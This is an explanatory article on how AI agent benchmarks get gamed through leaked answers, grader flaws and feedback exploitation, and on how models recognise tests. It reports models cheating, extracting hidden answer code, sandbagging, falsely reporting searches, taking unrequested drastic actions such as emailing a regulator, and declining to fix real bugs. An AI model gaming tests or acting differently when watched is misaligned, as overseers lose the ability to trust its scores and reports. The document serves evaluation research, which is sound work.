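The surest protection is to isolate the agent so its actions can't affect anything outside the test. This also makes the results easier to interpret, since the agent can't look up a solution and every agent faces the same conditions. But isolation removes live websites, other people, and services that change or that refuse requests. In Project Vend, for instance, many of the most revealing failures of the agent running the shop began with real customers.

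Evaluators can also limit an agent's access instead of removing it. Kapoor and colleagues gave their agent a separate virtual computer, checked on it daily and required a person's approval before the app went public. They stopped their practice runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. These measures limited the possible damage but did not stop the agent from inventing a phone number, so the researchers now recommend having a second agent monitor the first in real time. The monitor can also make mistakes, and it may notice an email only after the first agent has sent it.

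Isolation reduces a test's realism more for some jobs than for others. Carlini's agents could write a compiler without internet access because they had the tests and tools they needed. An isolated agent could also have written the breathing app, but it could not have taken the app through Apple's review, which was what Kapoor and colleagues wanted to test.

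## Shortcuts that open up as environments grow

A *shortcut* is any way to get the score without the ability the test is meant to measure. An isolated agent can't look up the answer online, but it may still come across shortcuts in its files, its tools or the grader's feedback, often during ordinary work.

### Where shortcuts come from

Shao and colleagues, who divided a test into four parts, also sort shortcuts by where they arise. The most common source in their data is an answer that is already public. In one SWE-bench Pro task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to the book catalogue OpenLibrary. It searched the project's public history, found the finished change and copied it. In another task from the same benchmark, someone had left the finished repair and the hidden tests in the agent's environment.

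A predictable task generator can also reveal the answer. One task was to develop a method for working out which variables in a data set cause which others. The generator always listed causes before their effects, so a method that assumed this order could determine the direction of every link without inferring it from the data. Its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639.

Feedback can also reveal hidden values. If a prediction of 7 is off by 2 and a prediction of 8 is off by 1, the hidden value must be 9. In the EdgeBench benchmark, an agent reconstructed hidden values this way over more than 400 submissions.

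Sometimes the fault is in the grader. One WildClawBench task was to summarize a book chapter. The agent read the chapter and stopped, and the grader gave full marks to the empty submission. In a test of a program's speed, the grader used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed run, so a program that stored its warm-up results could look them up in about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results is a normal programming technique, and a reviewer who didn't know how the grader worked would have seen nothing wrong with the code.

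### Available, used and credited

A score can still be correct when the answer was within the agent's reach. Shao and colleagues ask whether the test made a shortcut available (*expose*), whether the agent used it (*exploit*), and whether the grader gave credit for the result (*mislead*).

One of their cases concerns sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that each look at two positions and swap their contents if they are in the wrong order. For example, three numbers can be sorted by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. A task in the benchmark AutoLab asked the agent to search for the smallest network that sorts 16 inputs. The smallest known network, which has 60 comparisons, was already published, and the task description pointed to it. The agent submitted that network, its record contained no sign of a search, and the grader awarded the full score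 of 1.0.

All three steps are present, although the grader assessed the network correctly. A program can fully check such a network by running it on all 65,536 sequences of sixteen zeros and ones. The score was wrong only as a measure of the ability to discover networks.

In another AutoLab task, the agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables. The expected results were in a folder the agent could read, but it ignored them and wrote a real solution, so its score was sound. With the empty summary, the agent also exploited nothing, but its score was misleading.

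To measure the damage, Shao and colleagues subtract the score without the shortcut from the score with it:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended).

This requires a credible score for the same task with the shortcut removed. The sorting network has none, so its *G* is unknown. If the agent had scored 0.6 on an equally hard problem with no published solution, *G* would be about 0.4. The team found a usable comparison in five cases:

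| Case | Basis of the comparison | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| Empty chapter summary | Rescoring after a validity check | 1.00 |
| Loophole in an EdgeBench grader | Scores from EdgeBench's makers | 0.86 |
| Feedback that revealed the target in EdgeBench | Scores from EdgeBench's makers | 0.84 |
| Causes listed before effects | Tests without the revealing order | 0.62 |
| Copying from a source paper | Runs that did not copy | 0.45 |

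These gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 show how bad a shortcut can be, but they don't estimate the typical gap. The researchers constructed the fourth case deliberately, and the last compares runs that may have differed in other ways.

### An audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in the records of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. A program picked out relevant events, such as file reads and web searches. A model judge, usually GPT-5.5, decided whether each one satisfied the three steps and had to cite its evidence. The program then checked that the cited records existed.

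The judge flagged 31 of the 53 runs that people had also labelled. Of those, 29 had copied a source, and the judge missed nine others that had.

The results depend heavily on how the runs were chosen. Grouped by selection, they look like this:

| Runs audited | Number | With a supported finding |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science, passing runs only | 494 | 331 (67.0%) |
| AutoLab, one record per task | 36 | 24 (66.7%) |
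| Five sets chosen because they looked suspicious | 478 | 55 (11.5%) |
| Nine other sets | 1,377 | 21 (1.5%) |

The two highest rates are nearly equal but measure different things. Frontier Science is OpenAI's set of scientific research tasks. Most of the agents flagged there had found the paper behind the task and copied its solution. Of 960 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6, 494 passed. Counting every flagged pass as a failure would lower the pass rate from 51% to 17%, though some of those agents might have succeeded without the paper.

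The 24 findings in AutoLab are tasks where a shortcut was available. They include the table-combining task that the agent solved properly, so 66.7% is not the rate at which agents took shortcuts.

Neither rate applies to benchmarks in general. Outside these two, only 76 of 1,855 runs had a finding, and most of those came from the sets chosen for looking suspicious. The low rates also need caution, because four of the five sets with no findings were the team's own internal tests and the judge's settings varied between batches.

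### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Evaluators can also inspect a benchmark before looking at any runs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a checklist with three parts. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The items for this part include whether agents can access the answers and whether leftovers from one run affect the next. *Outcome validity* means that a passing grade indicates success. The *reporting* items cover statistical uncertainty and known flaws, among other things.

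The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting.

τ-bench, the test with simulated shop and airline customers, had a particularly simple flaw. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow one. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Its 38% beat the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o.

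An agent that understood the rules and refused the 19 impossible tasks earned its 38 points, so not every score was inflated. But suppose an agent gives up on those tasks in confusion and solves 9 of the 31 possible ones. It scores 28 out of 50, or 56%, although it solved only 29% of the tasks that required action. Separate scores for the possible and impossible tasks would reveal this.

Removing the impossible tasks would make the test less realistic, since a good agent has to know when to refuse. Evaluators can instead pair them with similar tasks that require action. Researchers at the ETH SRI Lab gave coding agents a bug that an earlier agent had failed to fix, and told them to make no change if it was already resolved. The bug was still there, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted no change in 70% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%. A test made only of resolved bugs would have counted this behavior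 as correct.

Other flaws distorted scores in both directions:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | Agents could replace the tests that graded them | 100% possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Test inputs varied in value but not in shape | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | Grader accepted irrelevant or empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
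| OSWorld (computer use) | Real websites had changed since the test was built | One agent's browser score 28 points too low |

Zhu and colleagues put the distortion at up to 100% in relative terms. For example, if an agent's true rate is 20%, a score of 40% is only 20 points too high, but 100% too high in relative terms.

The checklist finds flaws but doesn't measure how serious they are. Each item is worth one point, so Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-Lancer 80 out of 100 for task validity in their online scores, even though an agent could get full marks without solving any tasks. They gave SWE-bench Verified 100, but Shao and colleagues later found copied public solutions in 23 of 106 suspicious runs.

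### Which faults have been repaired

Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while it was still in development. Its grader had counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had not run. The repairs reduced overestimation by 33 points.

τ-bench has had several partial repairs. *SABER* (2025) released a corrected version after finding contradictory booking rules and customers who asked to pay with "the credit card" when they had several. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from Princeton University, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and recommends a version without them. The benchmark's makers at the company Sierra have adopted many corrections from users, which Barres dates to the release of τ³-bench in March 2026. Correcting individual answers doesn't remove the credit for doing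 nothing, however, because an unchanged database really is the right answer to an impossible request.

In May 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench fixed 28 of its 89 tasks. Most of the agents they retested scored higher, so the faults had mainly lowered scores. It is less clear whether SWE-Lancer, KernelBench and WebArena have been repaired, so it helps to check which version each agent was tested on before comparing their scores.

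### One model with three time horizons

Shortcuts can make even a carefully measured headline figure unusable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

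| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

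In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the evaluator leaves those five tasks out. The lowest figure is correct only if the model couldn't have solved any of the five honestly, and the highest only if it could have solved all of them. Leaving the five out gives a fair estimate only if they were as hard as the rest. In METR's case, doing so also meant that several of the most informative long tasks had no data.

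METR regards none of its three estimates as robust. It believes the model is not far beyond the best existing ones, but bases this on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. A better estimate would require rerunning the same tasks with the shortcuts closed. Subtracting 11.3 from 270 would not give a gap like *G*, because marking a cheating attempt as a failure does not show whether an honest attempt would have succeeded.

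### What the remedies cost

Isolating only the grading material barely reduces realism, since real jobs don't come with an answer key. Of AutoLab's 24 faults, 19 involved exposed information or weaknesses in the grading process. Evaluators could fix many of them by moving files elsewhere or using new inputs for each timed run. Cutting off the internet reduces realism much more, because programmers and researchers use it constantly. Restricting what an agent may do on its own computer also has drawbacks. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, prefers to give agents unrestricted access, because otherwise they waste time on permissions and the task becomes hard for an uninteresting reason.

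Randomising tasks works well when a program generates them. Shuffling the variables would have removed the shortcut in the causal task. But agents that receive different versions may face different levels of difficulty, so evaluators need more runs for a fair comparison. Randomisation can also remove clues that real workers use, such as columns that happen to be in chronological order. A bug from a real project has only one history, and reshuffling it would make the task more artificial.

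Keeping the grader and some tasks secret makes it harder to tailor an agent to them. It also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, which is a serious loss when so many answer keys have turned out to be wrong. A compromise is to publish some tasks and keep comparable ones private, since a much better score on the public tasks would suggest leakage. Delayed scores would have protected the hidden values in EdgeBench, but they would also have made the work less realistic, because a programmer normally runs tests many times a day and learns from each result.

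Reading the run records doesn't change the environment, so it doesn't make it less realistic. But it takes a lot of labour, and a model judge that reduces the labour will miss some cases. Reviewers also need access to the records. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning, but under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's report before publication. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Publishing the records would give everyone access, but would also put the tasks and their solutions online.

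In adversarial review, evaluators look for shortcuts before releasing a task. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, asks agents to cheat on a version of each proposed task, then studies the attempts that succeed. A related audit that he helped carry out found that agents could cheat on over 15% of the tasks in five public benchmarks. This figure measures vulnerability, since agents given ordinary instructions might not have tried to cheat. Adversarial review also reveals only the shortcuts that current agents can find, so evaluators have to repeat it as agents improve.

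This kind of review favours tasks that are easy to inspect. Bercovich says an ideal task fits in two paragraphs and has an unambiguous goal, because every extra sentence may add a requirement that the tests miss. He acknowledges the tension with realism. Many real projects have long, contradictory requirements, and a reviewer would struggle to rule out every shortcut in one.

Evaluators can run an agent that does nothing, or always gives the same answer, and publish its score. The checklist includes this precaution, which takes little effort and barely reduces realism or openness. For τ-bench, it would have revealed the 38% score before anyone used the benchmark to compare models.

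### When looking up the answer is part of the job

An engineer who needs a sorting network for 16 inputs should look up the published one rather than waste a week rediscovering it, and an employer would rightly prefer an agent that knew to do the same. Shao and colleagues point out that ordinary searching can be fully permitted and still make the score invalid as a measure of another ability. The sorting task gave reasonable evidence that the agent could deliver a good network, but poor evidence that it could discover one.

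The argument that agents should have web access because programmers do is weaker for old bugs. The programmer who first fixed the OpenLibrary problem couldn't copy the fix, because nobody had written it yet. The agent could copy it only because the evaluator set the task after the fix had been written. The same is true of a research question whose answer has since appeared in a paper. In these cases, web access makes the agent's tools more realistic but also gives it information that the people who first solved the problem didn't have. An evaluator could instead offer an archive of the web from before the solution appeared, but it would take work to build and would lack many live services.

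Reading the grader's files has no equivalent in real work. The closest comparison might be a contractor who learns exactly what an inspector will check and meets only those requirements, which is a reason to distrust the contractor's other work.

METR's definition of cheating covers methods the task forbids, so the same web search can be cheating under one set of instructions and good practice under another. METR also thinks prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators can avoid part of the dispute by stating which sources are allowed, running the tasks with and without web access, and publishing both scores. Employers whose problems mostly have published solutions would care more about the score with access, while those with new problems would care more about the score without it.

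## When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a mathematics problem as part of a test still has to solve it. Recognition distorts the results more when a test measures behaviour, such as honesty or restraint. Nearly any model can give an honest answer, but the evaluator wants to know whether it will do so in ordinary use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass, and its result will not reflect how it behaves outside the test.

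*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used. Suppose a model misleads users in 4% of real conversations, but recognises three quarters of test conversations and is always honest in those. The test will show a rate of 1%, however often the evaluator repeats it. Tests can also overstate bad behaviour. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences. They add that a model could also deliberately underperform on a test of ability.

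### What gives a test away

Many behaviour tests now run in settings that an AI model invents. One example is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. For each test, called an *audit*, an evaluator writes a short *seed instruction*, for example to find out whether a coding agent will hide a mistake. A model called the auditor then makes up the setting, plays the user and writes the tools' replies, and a judge model scores the transcript.

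An auditor given that instruction might invent a firm called TechCorp whose project has four tidy files and no change history. The agent might find an unprotected folder of executives' passwords with its second command. Real projects have old warnings, abandoned files and incomplete messages from colleagues, and an agent working on one would rarely come across such a temptation so soon.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that without enough guidance, Petri's auditor could define suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results and play unrealistic users. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examined the reasoning of a model that had correctly identified the tests. The model often described the test records as "too clean". Giving the auditor real code made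 this much less common, but the model pointed to inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more details to keep track of.

Souly and colleagues distinguish cues in the environment, such as a fake tool reply, from cues in the task itself. Evaluators can make the tool reply more realistic without changing what they measure. But if they want to know whether a model would resist being shut down, they have to threaten it with shutdown, and the threat looks like a test.

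### Three ways to measure recognition

Li and colleagues asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the record's purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. The models reached 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

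These scores depend partly on who wrote the real records. When six models each judged conversations written by all six, they all rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues regard sorting as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can't tell tests from real use when asked is unlikely to notice the difference unasked. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

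Evaluators can also count how often a model mentions, unasked, that it may be in a test. Souly and colleagues had models act as research assistants in an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so less often, in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, although it was slightly better than Sonnet at telling these tests from ordinary use when asked.

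Such a count misses cases where a model recognises a test and behaves differently without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Yet over 93.9% of each model's 3,000 responses showed no sign of awareness. The classifier's success doesn't prove that the models used the distinction. Its test prompts came from an honesty benchmark and its real ones from public chats, so it may have detected a difference in subject or style.

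*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a program expects, to its Python code only when it is being tested. The hints reveal when the model has recognised a test, even if its reasoning never mentions one. Because researchers trained this habit deliberately, it can't show how often ordinary models recognise tests without saying so. Outsiders often can't even count the cases where a model's reasoning does mention suspecting a test, because companies withhold or summarise that reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) had to leave models out of its count for this reason.

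The third method varies a test's realism but keeps the task the same, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kissane and colleagues used five debugging tasks that each included a check no repair could pass, and the user told the agent not to alter the checks. In one version the auditor invented everything, while in another it could draw on real system prompts (the standing instructions a product gives its model), tool descriptions and code.

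Kissane and colleagues measured realism with the *realism win rate*. A judge model compares one test record with one real record and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. The real materials raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often, so greater realism exposed no hidden misbehaviour here. However, the judge still identified the test in about two thirds of the pairs, and the researchers note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which setting it is in.

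Other experiments show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, inserting or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. When researchers instead altered models' internal sense of being tested, the size and direction of the effect differed between models.

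### Tests built from real conversations

A test made from real conversations avoids most invented details. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a trial of this method before the model's release. OpenAI removed identifying details from users' conversations with GPT-5.2 and deleted the last reply in each. It then had GPT-5.4 write a new reply and used automatic graders to label the results. From these labels it estimated, for example, that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies.

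Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, later checked such estimates against what happened after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four OpenAI models. The team also had GPT-5.2 classify its own records as tests or real use, and searched its reasoning for suspicions that someone was testing its behaviour:

| Records | Classified as a test when asked | Suspicion in the reasoning |
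|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Real conversations with a new last reply | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% |

The regenerated conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones. When asked, the model identified all the SWE-bench records as tests, apparently from obvious signs such as the format of the request. SWE-bench tests ability, so it is unsurprising that the model did not suspect a test of its behaviour.

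The method was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's older test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

Its estimates of the actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and were no better overall. They did better where the rate changed a lot, improving on that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The worst estimate was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

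Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the software that regenerated the replies and the live product. Without these differences, they calculate, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release. The same graders labelled both the pre-release and post-release replies. If a grader overlooks a certain kind of deception, it will do so in both sets, and the forecast will look accurate.

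Privacy limits which conversations OpenAI can use in its tests and who can check the results. The main study used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. Outsiders don't have these records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Estimates based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

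People also change how they use a model, especially when it gains new tools. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the product may explain part of this.

Rare failures are harder to detect. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million old conversations. A larger sample helps only if it contains situations that could trigger the failure.

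Tool use is hard to reproduce in a test because a conversation doesn't record everything the tools can reach. If an agent edited files and queried a server in March, the evaluator can't restore that server in June, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems risks the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to some services. A detector trying to pick out the real session chose the imitation 11.6% of the time without this help and 49.5% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the detector and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a different model might notice flaws that this one missed.

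### Filters that make simulated audits more realistic

Replayed conversations rarely contain the temptations that worry evaluators most, so simulated audits are still needed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a *realism filter*, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the tested model receives it and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the filter is off by default in the current version. When the filter is on, an action needs a realism score of at least 0.6 to pass.

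Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions to add specific names and places and to make opportunities for bad behaviour appear later and less obviously. For Claude models, the filter alone reduced stated suspicions of being tested by a median of 37.2%, the new instructions alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. Some models then missed the opportunities, and a model that never opens the folder of passwords gets a clean record without having shown restraint.

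Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a method called critique refinement in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. The auditor drafts four versions of each action. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The table gives the realism win rates for each tested model, which also acted as the judge.

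| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | Critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

A second technique, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding harness such as Claude Code, so the instructions and tools are genuine, although the auditor still makes up the replies. For GPT-5.5 in coding audits, DISH raised the win rate from 0.1% to 3%, and combining it with a version of critique refinement raised the rate to 9%, while the realism filter never exceeded 1%.

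The extra realism also changed what the audits tested. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no person to turn to. The refined audits never produced that combination, so GPT-5.5's misbehaviour score fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. A change in the score therefore doesn't show that a model had behaved differently because it recognised the test.

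### One model judging what another finds realistic

The realism win rate depends on a judge model, whose verdicts can change with the order in which it sees the records. In *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, Menon and Aranguri (2026) gave judges the same pairs of records in both orders. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, test records won 30 to 43 percentage points more often when they came second. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

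Menon and Aranguri also had the judges rate each record by itself. On average, every test record scored below every real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. But when Sonnet 4.5 compared records in pairs, with the order balanced, it gave the tests a win rate of 28% to 45%. Kissane and colleagues also used Sonnet 4.5 as their judge, so their 32.8% may overstate how close the audits came to real use. The rise from 4.6% is more reliable, because the same judge rated both versions.

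Judges can also misjudge what real use looks like. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests, and it rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than harmless ones. A filter with this bias could make an audit blander instead of more realistic. Using the tested model as its own critic avoids having to predict what another model will notice, but it lets the tested model influence its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model exploited this, but did not investigate it in depth.

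### Whether realism can keep pace

Ahlqvist and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. Win rates rose for all four models as they used more computing power on each action, so evaluators may be able to make tests more realistic by using more computing power as models improve. Souly and colleagues also came close to matching real use on ordinary coding tasks. When their models compared real sessions with careful imitations of the same tasks, the best model identified the imitation only 62% of the time. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe another approach, LURE, which replays a real agent's session and adds the test only at the end.

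There are two main reasons for doubt, the first being that newer models recognise tests better. Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 real coding sessions, again keeping the task the same, and neither of their techniques alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The second reason is that some tasks look like tests however realistic the setting is. In a scenario where an agent could prevent its own shutdown, Kissane and colleagues got a win rate near 0% even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the new version raised it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports a similar limit in tests of flattery, where more natural user messages did not make whole audits harder to recognise.

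Souly and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour in a test is still a fair guide if the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use. This works for unusual requests that real users make, and evaluators can check it against real conversations. It is less useful for dangers such as an agent sabotaging its developer's safety research, because there may be no real cases to compare. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when highly confident of not being caught.
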